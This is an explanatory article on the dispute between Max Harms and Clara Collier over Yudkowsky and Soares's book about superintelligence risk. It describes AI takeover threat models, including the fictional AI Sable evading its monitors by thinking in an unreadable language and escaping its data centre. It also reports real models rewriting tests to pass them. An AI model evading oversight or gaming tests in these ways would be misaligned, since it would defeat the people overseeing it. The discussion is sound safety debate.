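# Max Harms's "Contra Collier on IABIED" and the dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

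## The book, Collier's review and Harms's rebuttal

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an artificial superintelligence by any current or foreseeable method would lead to human extinction, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from trying. A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds humans at essentially every mental task. The danger they describe comes from a failure of alignment. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and an AI that pursues other goals is misaligned.

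Yudkowsky has worked on the subject for 25 years. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a superintelligence. He soon came to fear superintelligence and turned the organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), towards the risks. Soares joined in 2014 and is its president. Clara Collier, of the magazine Asterisk, tells this history in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book. She calls Yudkowsky the founder of the field of AI safety and thinks that most people in it probably came because of him, directly or indirectly. She also thinks that MIRI has become increasingly isolated within the field.

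Max Harms, who answered her, is an alignment researcher at MIRI, according to his later reply to another reviewer, so he is not a neutral party. Both he and Collier call themselves rationalists, members of a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and the group blog LessWrong. Harms posted his rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), on LessWrong, and the site's index dates it to 20 September 2025. Collier had replied in the comments by 23 September, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described her reply in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). She has also revised her review, which now mentions Yudkowsky's response to an earlier version and uses "fast takeoff" in places where Harms quoted "intelligence explosion".

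### The argument of the book

Harms borrowed a summary of the book's central claims from another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, who thought the authors were overconfident but the book was much needed. A shortened version of the summary follows.

1. Superintelligence is possible and will come eventually. Machines have advantages over brains in speed, memory and the capacity to improve themselves. Chess and Go programs did not stop at the human level when they reached it.
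2. AI minds are alien, and nobody understands them well enough to give them reliable values. Developers grow today's systems by gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little until its output improves. No one designs the mechanisms that come out.
3. Training cannot simply make an AI nice. A system trained for general competence acquires goals of its own as a side effect, and a high level of intelligence does not push those goals towards human ones.
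4. Nearly any goal rewards seeking power. Whatever an AI wants in the long run, it will do better if it stays switched on, controls resources and removes threats. Humans compete for the resources and can reach the switch.
5. There is only one chance, since a failure on the first try would be catastrophic. Wildeford's comparison is with a new college graduate who must build a flawless nuclear reactor at the first attempt.
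6. Superintelligence built with current or foreseeable methods will therefore cause human extinction, with near certainty and however good the builder's intentions.
7. The only rational course is an immediate, verifiable, worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with treaties and with monitoring of the computing hardware.

Wildeford adds that readers who do not accept the seventh step should at least support building the means to pause later. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a worthwhile start but not enough.

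The fourth step does not depend on malice. The authors expect an AI to be indifferent to humans, just as humans destroy many things they do not hate because those things are in the way. Reviewers often missed this, and Mowshowitz corrected one of them, the AI critic Gary Marcus, for arguing that present systems show no ill will. Marcus nonetheless agreed that alignment is unsolved and very hard, that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that governments should worry more than they do. He objected to the claims that an AI would "inevitably" want to be rid of humans and would inevitably defeat them. Mowshowitz praised the book highly but also called its authors overconfident. Reviewers who already took the danger seriously, including Collier, mostly disagreed about how strong the conclusion should be.

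### Collier's charge

Collier says early on that she worries about superintelligent AI herself. She describes a now-thriving field of researchers who think that AI may soon match or exceed human intelligence and has a real chance of taking over the world. Some expect extinction, but most disagree with MIRI on important points, above all on whether a single AI will rapidly gain the power to defeat everyone else. Bloggers such as Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers despite such differences. Collier would not, because she thinks slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for substantially different research and policy.

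Collier finds the book easier to read than the authors' earlier writings but "significantly less coherent". She writes that its biggest weakness is that both authors are "persistently unable to update their priors". Rationalists use "prior", a term from statistics, for what a person believes before seeing new evidence. Updating a prior means revising that belief in response to the evidence.

Yudkowsky set out the core of the MIRI worldview on mailing lists and group blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008, and Collier finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book is the same story, even though the technology has changed completely since then. In 2008 Yudkowsky was describing programs that people would write by hand, each with its own architecture. For years he doubted that neural networks would amount to much, a mistake he has since admitted. The leading systems of 2025 are neural networks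 that learn from huge quantities of human text. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss these systems at length but reach the same conclusions as before.

Her clearest example is chapter five, where the authors defend the claim that an AI with alien values would kill everyone. They answer five objections: that the AI might find humans useful, trade with them, find a use for some other variant of humans, keep humans as pets, or not care enough to kill them. Collier thinks some of the answers are good, but it bothers her that people had already raised all five objections in 2008. She calls the book a regression and advises newcomers who want the real argument to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

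### Harms's reply

Harms opens by expressing disappointment, because he had read Asterisk since its beginning and had hoped for much from its review. He agrees with Collier that details matter, and names Alexander and Wildeford as critics who argued over details without losing sight of the larger picture. He puts "rebuttal" in quotation marks and gives two motives for writing it: to push back where he thinks Collier is wrong, and to have someone show him what he is missing. Several times he says that he is confused and would like her to explain. In a footnote, he apologises for any anger that crept in. When a reader commented that one of his challenges was aimed at a claim Collier had not made, he agreed that his anger had turned into snark there.

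Harms spends most of the post rejecting two of Collier's claims: that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI faster and faster), and that gradual progress would allow more than one attempt at alignment. He then gives a long list of what he calls nitpicks, including his answer to the charge of stale thinking.

Collier had anticipated that answer. She wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares would say the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on any particular architecture, and asked why they then spend so many pages on particular architectures. Harms enthusiastically agrees that the argument never rested on how people build AIs, so he sees a new way of building them as no reason to drop it. He says the pages on present systems serve to show that Yudkowsky and Soares know the technology, to start from products the public has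 heard of, and to make clear how little researchers understand of what goes on inside. He also reports one change of emphasis, though hardly the kind Collier was hoping for. Yudkowsky used to warn of an AI that shared nearly all human values but lacked one or two that mattered. He had told Harms a few days earlier that the book makes little of this because current methods are too crude to come that close.

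Harms has the better argument on this limited point, since age doesn't make a conclusion wrong, and an objection from 2008 still needs an answer if people still make it. Collier's stronger objection concerns a failed forecast. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that Collier had misrepresented the authors' views in other respects but agreed that this forecast had turned out "quite wrong". He added that, as a result, AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman might help with alignment research. Mowshowitz still called the forecast more right than wrong, since the period in between will probably last years rather than decades, though he too considered those years a major source of hope.

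### Eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid anyone to hold more than eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI) of the best 2024 grade unless international monitors could watch them. Collier notes that the largest training runs used tens of thousands of GPUs. She writes that, to more mainstream AI safety organisations, Yudkowsky and Soares's position means giving up valuable work for policies that nobody could implement and that would "tank the global economy" if anybody did. Harms took this as Collier's own claim, but she was reporting what those organisations think, though she does call the proposal draconian herself.

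Collier also ties the proposal to a set of beliefs about AI, including that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code would hardly depend on how much hardware it had. Harms replies that he has never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously suggest this, and asks for a source. The proposal supports Harms on this point, since there would be little reason to track chips if hardware did not matter.

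Harms asks how monitoring would do such damage. He notes that eight top chips cost more than $200,000. He quotes the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares put the price of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in mid-2025, at about $30,000. They point out that its power and cooling needs suit it to a data centre, and that few people keep dozens of them at home. They add that ChatGPT and other existing tools could stay in service, and they favour exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight. Harms, who describes himself as broadly libertarian, compares the scheme to policing nuclear weapons and thinks a government could track chips while leaving almost everyone's privacy almost entirely intact.

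Harms then builds a stronger version of the objection for Collier. If the next generation of AI would bring huge economic gains without killing anyone, a halt would leave the world poorer than it might have been. He accepts this reasoning, though he notes that nobody knows the next generation would be safe. But he denies that a halt would tank the economy, because ordinary growth would continue and nobody would become poorer than before. He concedes in a footnote that shares in Nvidia, and presumably other technology companies, would fall, but says their prices reflect gains that the market expects and has not yet had.

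Collier did not address this in her replies, but other readers did. One estimated that more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, depended on AI, and that AI investment made up perhaps 20% of current US growth. That reader expected a large market crash and maybe a small recession, but was unsure whether "tanking" was the right word. Another thought it was not, because governments pass measures that cut growth by a fifth all the time, which would take an economy growing at 2% a year down to 1.6%. A third, who still opposed building superintelligence, replied that the loss would not be brief, because a halt would cut off the main source of future growth, and poor countries need growth to become rich. A fourth proposed defining "tanking" as a fall of more than 10% in the S&P 500, and noted that rival safety plans would probably meet that definition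 too if they involved stopping or slowing AI at some point.

These readers were pricing something different from what Harms had asked about. A register of chips costs little, but the halt it exists to enforce is expensive, and has probably become more so since. Jim Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) found in October 2026 that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the index's value. That share is not comparable with the 10% in the commenter's definition, because it counts the whole value of each company, including eight utilities, and not just the part that depends on AI. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, posted on the blog Bayesian Investor in May 2026, is a closer guide. It assumes that an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and estimates a median fall of 27.8% in the S&P 500. The estimate ranges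 from 22.5% to 31.8%, depending on how central AI is to economic growth. This is one investor's model, but even its lowest estimate is more than twice the commenter's 10%.

People spend according to what their shares are worth, so it would not be enough for Harms to reply that all of this is still share prices. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) attributed the strong growth of American consumption in the third quarter of 2026 to stock gains, and warned that the economy was vulnerable to a collapse in AI. If Baker is right, a crash would soon reduce shop sales and wages, and some people would be poorer than before. Harms had said a halt would not cause this.

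## Whether the argument needs a sudden jump in capability

The chip proposal depends on the book's conclusion, and Collier's main complaint is about the argument Yudkowsky and Soares give for it. She thought they relied on an intelligence explosion without explaining why one should happen. Part of the dispute with Harms came from treating several terms for rapid progress as interchangeable.

### Three claims about the pace of progress

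An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI. It could cause a fast takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short period, but a takeoff that quick counts as fast whatever causes it. A discontinuity is a large jump in capability from one system to the next, well beyond what earlier systems and trends suggested.

Growth can be continuous and still very fast. Suppose some measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the AIs are now helping. The measure stands at 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18 and 8 after 21, and it reaches 1,024 about seventeen hours before the end of the second year. It never skips a value, so anyone who measured often enough would find no gap in the line, yet it rises 128-fold in the last three months. This is an intelligence explosion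 and a fast takeoff without a discontinuity. (In practice a shortage of chips or something else would bend the curve before it went vertical.)

A discontinuity can also occur without a lasting change in the growth rate. If a measure usually rises by 10% a year and one new design raises it by 160%, about ten years of progress arrive at once, and growth may then return to 10% a year.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition of "slow takeoff", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even slow takeoff would be drastic by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky's main guess was that growth would stay near 5% a year, giving no such warning, until everyone suddenly died.

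He argued that the effects can be abrupt without a gap in the technology, and granted that some part of the process will always look continuous. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. The difference in ability is small, and the second AI might come only hours after the first.

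### Harms's answers to the original charge

In her review, which Harms quotes at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier described a feedback loop that escalates until a single AI exceeds all humans together in every mental ability. She called this probably the most controversial premise among people who worry seriously about superintelligence. She found it baffling that Yudkowsky and Soares gave it two sentences in their introduction, since it was "load-bearing for everything that follows". She also thought the premise far from obvious, because neural networks had improved continuously for years through steady algorithmic progress and growing computing power. She accepted that this could not rule out a future explosion, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain why they expected one.

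Harms agrees that MIRI has talked about intelligence explosions since its early days, and he and Yudkowsky both think one is at least somewhat likely. To see whether the book's argument depends on one, he goes through Wildeford's summary step by step. He thinks the first four steps, from the possibility of superintelligence to the usefulness of power for nearly any goal, hold however fast AI improves. He allows a partial exception for people's present lack of skill at aligning AIs, which would matter less if progress is slow, because they may learn how before the AIs become dangerous. He guesses that Collier thinks the fifth step, the claim that there is only one chance, depends on an explosion.

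This shows that "everything" is too strong. Speed still matters, because the book's conclusion is about current and foreseeable methods, and the methods people will have depend partly on how much time they have to develop them.

Collier also tied the explosion to a single dominant AI. Harms sees no reason why several systems couldn't take off roughly in parallel, and says he imagined this in his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. He thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is that the first AI to take off seizes everything. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. In the online supplement, they describe the question of one AI or many as a hard call.

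Both sides appeal to AI 2027, a scenario in which forecasters imagined the coming years of AI development. Collier cited it as a relatively extreme view that still gives humans plenty of chances, because several competing AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years. Harms replies that the forecasters extended what looked like a predictable trajectory and arrived at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. In his reading, the competing AIs matter mainly because the race between them makes things harder. People in the scenario get warnings, as they do in the book, but they lose control because they fail to stop in time. The scenario shows that an explosion can grow out of continuous progress, and Mowshowitz answered Collier on this point with "Extend curves." It is not evidence, however, that the trends will continue.

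Harms's last answer is about Sable, the AI whose takeover Yudkowsky and Soares narrate in the middle of the book. Sable's capability does not explode until it already has full control of the planet. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their case does not need such an explosion. The story does open with the discovery of a new scaling law, a regular relation between the computing power put into an AI and its performance. Harms compares this discovery to real advances such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and says the argument does not depend on the discovery either.

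### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

In her reply to Harms, Collier agrees that her original wording was not accurate. She says she had written drafts with finer distinctions between the terms, then chose "the most extreme formulation". She still maintains that the book's argument requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between earlier systems and the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have told a story without a discontinuity, but she thinks they are wrong.

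Collier gives three reasons for thinking that the book's argument needs a sudden jump. Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, gains its dangerous abilities overnight. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on comparisons with engineering problems that people had to tackle without knowing what to expect. And in arguing that present alignment techniques must fail, they assume that those techniques reveal little about future AIs. Collier says the case may be plausible without a discontinuity, but she cannot see how it could be certain. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not justified their near certainty, but she does not claim that gradual progress would be safe.

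Collier also changed the review itself. Harms quoted her as calling the intelligence explosion "a key plank of the MIRI story". She now describes fast takeoff as a key plank of "previous iterations" of the story, and she has removed the "load-bearing" remark. She reports Yudkowsky's response that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but disagrees. Without "some radical discontinuity", she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Near the beginning, however, she still describes the explosion as essential to MIRI's account of why a superintelligence would want to kill everyone, which is that its values would warp beyond recognition during the explosion.

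The new wording also creates a difficulty, because Collier defines fast takeoff as progress that is both rapid and sharp, which combines speed with step size. She argues against fast takeoff on the grounds that recent progress, though fast, has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. This is evidence against a discontinuity but not against speed, because a predictable curve can be steep. Collier could be right that Yudkowsky's argument needs a discontinuity even if he is right that it does not need fast takeoff.

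### The night Sable thinks

In the story, a company called Galvanic sets Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that "a new sort of mind begins to think". Collier reads this literally. By her account, Sable realises for the first time that it wants new skills, and that it can get them immediately by changing its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It then finds a plan that gets around its trained resistance to breaking out of the data centre. It also develops neuralese, reasoning in vectors of numbers instead of words. She attributes all of this to one breakthrough, parallel scaling, which lets the company make Sable more capable by running more of it at once.

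She then poses a dilemma for Yudkowsky and Soares. If Sable is only a stronger version of existing models, people should be able to contain it using what they have learned from those models' failures. If those lessons do not carry over, Sable must be something new.

One commenter replied that Sable has the same general ability as before, to look at a problem and generate solutions until one works. Anthropic's Claude models had rewritten tests to pass them, and OpenAI's o3 had rewritten an accidentally unsolvable evaluation. The commenter thought the same drives, with more computing power, would lead an AI to get around its safeguards.

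Another commenter went through Collier's summary line by line and suggested that every sentence of it might be false. Galvanic's engineers had built neuralese into Sable from the start, and the book gives the size of the vectors, 16,384 numbers. The story involves three technical advances, not one. The commenter thought that a single generation of real models had involved about as many: training with external tools, training on problems with checkable answers, and training on text written by other AIs. Sable's thoughts about how to avoid retraining were not new, since Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI models had been having them since 2024. The commenter also argued that in any story, however gradual its progress, some AI has to be the first to find a successful escape plan. The commenter conceded that the story was somewhat less continuous than the most likely future, but did not think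 it relied on magic technology.

Collier accepted the correction about neuralese and narrowed her claim. She said that an existing model may suggest, when asked, that it would like new skills, but Sable changes itself during training, deliberately and unprompted, to reason better. The book mentions no earlier AI that could do this, she added. The commenter agreed that this was a new capability and "in some sense discontinuous" with what came before in the story, and said they had partly misunderstood each other.

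Collier's other surviving point concerns page 123 of the book, where Sable has accumulated so many thoughts about how to think that they end up in something like a different language. The difference is like that between the language of science and the language of folk theory. Nobody at Galvanic planned the new language or can read it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Galvanic's monitors to alarms that trigger on thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. Such an alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it doesn't go off when someone thinks about electricity and air pressure instead.

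Another commenter used this passage to repair Collier's argument. The commenter said she was wrong that Sable invents neuralese, but that it does invent a way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its overseers in one step. A more continuous story might not have had such a step. The same commenter suggested two ways Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid this objection. A change in Sable's thinking could have scrambled its reasoning so that the monitors couldn't follow it, without making Sable any more capable. Or Galvanic might have relaxed its guardrails as a test, and Sable might have behaved well until the company left them relaxed. The commenter did not think neuralese was essential either, since an overseer that doesn't understand sarcasm could lose track of a model that thinks in plain English as soon as the model learns to be sarcastic.

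These alternatives are the best answer to Collier in the thread, because in each of them oversight fails without any jump in capability. They also fit what Yudkowsky had argued in 2021. Suppose an AI's chance of escaping rises smoothly from 1% to 99% over two years, and it tries only once the chance passes 95%. Its behaviour changes suddenly although its capability does not, and the first attempt its operators see will probably succeed.

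Collier calls the book a discontinuity story for a slightly different reason, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares believe deep capabilities must defeat shallow safeguards at some level of intelligence. She objects that calling the safeguards shallow assumes they will fail, and she asks how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one. The objection is fair, though capability can reach that level gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares need to defend the claim that such a level exists and that people will not be ready when an AI reaches it, but they do not need to show that AI will get there in one leap.

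Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, has only one quibble with the story. In a footnote to *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he objects that Galvanic discovers parallel scaling and then massively increases the scale all at once. He would expect engineers to raise it step by step, if only for practical reasons. But he does not find it hugely unrealistic that such a technique could improve capabilities as quickly as it does in the story, and he does not think smaller steps would have saved anyone, given how incautious he expects an AI company to be. He rejects the book's thesis for other reasons, so he has no stake in defending its plot.

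On a close reading, Harms is right that Sable takes over without an intelligence explosion, and Collier is right that the story contains at least one abrupt new ability. Yudkowsky and Soares could have removed that ability and kept most of their argument. Saying so would have helped, since they were writing for readers new to the argument.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky once expected AI to cross the range between a village idiot and Einstein in almost no time. That was a forecast of fast takeoff, and the years AI has spent in that range are evidence against it. They are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could still begin near the top of the range, where AIs become useful researchers. They also provide little evidence about thresholds, because AI could still reach one through gradual progress.

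Mowshowitz drew hope from the extra time, and thinks even months could help a lot if people used them well. But he warns against being reassured by the word "slow", since the progress people now call slow is remarkably fast by any other standard. He also thinks Collier's demand for a defence of the explosion misunderstands the book's claim. The book argues about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and leaves open when or whether anyone will.

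That answers the demand, but the forecast still failed, which gives Yudkowsky some reason to reconsider how much people could do in those years. Collier could have emphasized this more, because it supports her without relying on a sudden jump in capability.

### The pace of progress in 2026

When Collier and Harms wrote, AI-driven acceleration of AI research was mostly a prediction. By November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had tried to measure it at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR spent eleven weeks there reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively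 credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is very uncertain. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's central estimate at 1.9 times the old pace, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR could not tell whether the estimate fell because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses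 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

If the estimate is roughly right, the feedback loop that Collier wanted the authors to justify has started, at least at one company. That makes an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was in September 2025, but progress may not keep accelerating. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the company will make six years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, in three years. If the pace doubles again each year, to four and then eight times the old rate, it will make fourteen years' worth in the same period.

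Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) considers a steeper case. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The estimate depends mostly on that condition. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on research without them.

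Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, describes something similar. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes a 29 November interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but faster releases don't necessarily mean faster growth in capability. A lab chief's account of the lab's own products is also weaker evidence than an outside assessment.

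Neither Collier nor Harms can tell from any of this whether a discontinuity is coming. Anthropic's index tracks models the company has already built, so a model like Sable would appear there only after someone had run it.

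## Whether gradual progress allows more than one attempt

Even if AI improves without a sudden jump, Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Their reasoning concerns the critical attempt, which is the first time anyone builds an AI that could take control of the world if it were misaligned. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point people will build an AI that could take over if it were misaligned.
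2. If that AI is misaligned, nobody will be able to undo the failure.
3. What people learn from weaker AIs beforehand will not be enough to get it right.
4. Therefore everyone dies.

Collier thinks the premises depend on the speed of progress, though none of them mentions it. In a passage that Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she writes that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She thinks the claim that there is only one chance assumes, without saying so, that today's AIs are too unlike a superintelligence for present work to matter.

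### Practice and the real attempt

Harms compares the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers detect so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone. Earlier work can therefore be useful without giving people more than one attempt.

He also tries to make the best case for Collier's view, which is that if AIs develop smoothly, people will spend some time with minds about as intelligent as their own before they face far smarter ones. They will often fail with the weaker AIs and learn from it, as a player in a role-playing game fights minor enemies to prepare for the final boss. Harms sees some truth in this and favours a long, slow period of study, as long as it does not make people overconfident or speed AI up. But he says this is practice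 on related and probably easier problems. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, its makers learn something, but they still have no experience with an AI that could have succeeded.

Harms is right about how to count attempts, but the count matters less than he suggests. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also a first attempt, and it usually goes well because the training was good. The more important question is whether practice on weaker AIs prepares people for the first one able to take over. Harms says it might not, because an AI too weak to take over gains nothing by planning to, so the first AI that could succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. He calls this a hard call and says his argument does not depend on it.

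In a later post, Harms partially apologized to Collier and other gradualists. He had assumed that any imperfectly aligned AI with the power to take over would cause a catastrophe. He now thinks nearly corrigible AIs are probably an exception (a corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down). Such an AI might leave people in charge even when it could overpower them, so they could carefully fix its remaining flaws. This weakens the premise that nobody could undo a failure. Harms, who researches corrigibility himself, doubts that AI companies will build such an AI without much tighter restrictions and far more competence than they now show. He also repeats the book's warning that anyone with a clever scheme for getting several tries has only one try at making the scheme work.

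### Whether a superintelligence could take over

Harms had defined the "It" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Clara Collier replies that this definition hides the assumption that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of takeover, which she doubts. She calls takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on the world as well as on the AI, so no particular IQ guarantees it. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. In her view, the outcome in that range depends on how people respond, with other AIs helping them.

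Her main example is biology, which has a large role in the book's takeover story. Designs made by computer simulation might fail because the data are too sparse or the simulations too crude. The biologists she consulted all doubted that anything like the story could happen without many rounds of experiments, which take a long time to set up. She thinks the same may be true of persuasion and prediction.

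Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would extract all it could from existing data, build in wide margins for error and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories, as Kraus (2025) summarises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus grants that this could speed up the work a great deal, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent microscopic factories that copy themselves. People could also make a takeover harder by using cheap language models to check a powerful AI's memory and emails for signs of malice, and by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories.

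Harms told Collier that they probably disagreed most deeply on this question, but he didn't pursue it with her. He returned to it in his reply to Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who saw a 20% chance that a superintelligence would be unable to kill or disempower everyone. Harms found this plausible, but asked why an AI that nobody suspects would have to experiment in secret. He wrote that it could have money, friends and access to laboratories. It might need no technology more exotic than robots with guns, or it might persuade people to hand over the world.

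Harms's answer works only while nobody suspects the AI. If people are already wary, slow and visible experiments give them time to step in, as Collier says. But better defences may only postpone the critical attempt. They raise the level of ability an AI needs, and if AIs keep improving faster than the defences do, one will eventually reach it. Developers also could not tell how close an AI was to that level from its test scores alone, because the level depends partly on the world's defences.

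### Losing control by degrees

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who commented on Harms's post, denies that there will be a critical attempt. He expects waves of AIs to take on more and more control, with no single system deciding the outcome. In his view, companies can release imperfect AIs, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, misbehaved.

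Barnett compares this to the genetic enhancement of people. If the technology kept improving, enhanced people would eventually outdo everyone else in every way that mattered, but nobody would ever create "the superhuman". Each generation would be a little more capable than the last and would hold more of the wealth and power in companies and governments. At some point the enhanced could seize control by force, but Barnett thinks they would more likely acquire it through ordinary economic and political processes.

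One commenter replied that the argument depends on whether there will ever be an AI whose misalignment people could not contain, not on any level of intelligence or on which AI counts as the first superintelligence. A critic can say that no such AI will ever exist because checks and balances will hold at every stage, or that by the time one does, people will be good enough at alignment to succeed the first time. The commenter understood Barnett to expect that people would stay in control, and called this a fair way to reject the premise.

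Barnett's analogy suggests otherwise, because the unenhanced people in it still lose control, though slowly. This loss sounds harmless because the enhanced people would be their descendants and would presumably care about them, but whether AIs would care about people is the question in dispute.

Another commenter thought the point of no return could come long before anyone recognised a takeover. If progress was gradual, this commenter expected competition to carry everyone towards an outcome nobody wanted, with no clear signal to stop. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI, but readers of the same post were now citing AI's share of that value as a reason not to halt. The commenter asked whether halting would be any easier in another five years. This is the best reply to Barnett, because it accepts his picture of the transition and questions only whether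 people will correct course. Companies fix faults that annoy their customers, but they have less reason to fix a growing dependence on AI that makes them money.

Gradual progress might produce near misses that frighten people into acting. Bentham's Bulldog thought it 60% likely that, if alignment had failed, people would catch a dangerous AI in time and shut it down. Harms replied that the AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, join forces, win and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps is 80% likely, multiplying the probabilities gives about a 33% chance of all five. That is probably too low given those numbers, because people frightened enough to join forces are also more likely to agree on a ban. But Harms also worries that after something like an AI-made bioweapon, governments would shut down civilian research and race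 each other with state projects.

### Learning before the critical attempt

Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. In a passage quoted in a comment under Harms's post, Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they "can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" beforehand. A commenter on Shlegeris's review answered that Yudkowsky's view is closer to saying that people can't learn *enough*. Harms reads Yudkowsky the same way and imagines him calling present work insufficient rather than irrelevant.

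That version is easier to defend, but it makes the premise a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that people will not learn enough in the time they have, which is difficult when nobody knows how much they need to learn or how long they will have.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom the same comment quotes, thinks AIs themselves could do much of the learning. He considers large, sudden leaps unlikely, though he allows that AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years. He complains that the book skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence, when people could put vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. He envisions people first aligning an AI slightly below the human level, then using its help to align one at about that level, then using both to help align a more capable one, and so on. By the time of the critical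 attempt, people would have experience with AIs only slightly weaker than the new one, and those AIs would be helping them.

The plan works only if people can trust the AI's help. In a podcast interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that proposes an alignment method and predicts how it will perform. The predictions all come true while the AI being aligned is too weak to kill anyone, but the method fails once safety depends on it. He adds that people have argued for ten years over whether he or Christiano is right about alignment, though both are honest and human, and that it would be harder to judge proposals from alien minds that might be lying. Harms compares the situation to getting banking software from a contractor you don't trust, where checking 90% of the code does not make your money safe.

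In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris notes that Yudkowsky and Soares often say that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with techniques like today's, but often leave out the qualification about techniques. He has considerable sympathy for the qualified claim. The unqualified claim requires them to show that nothing that changes before superintelligence is built will affect the outcome. Powerful AIs may have been in use for years by then, and researchers will be much more used to AIs doing harmful things that nobody intended. Shlegeris finds almost nothing about these changes in the book. He thinks that the years before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most of the effort should go into using them.

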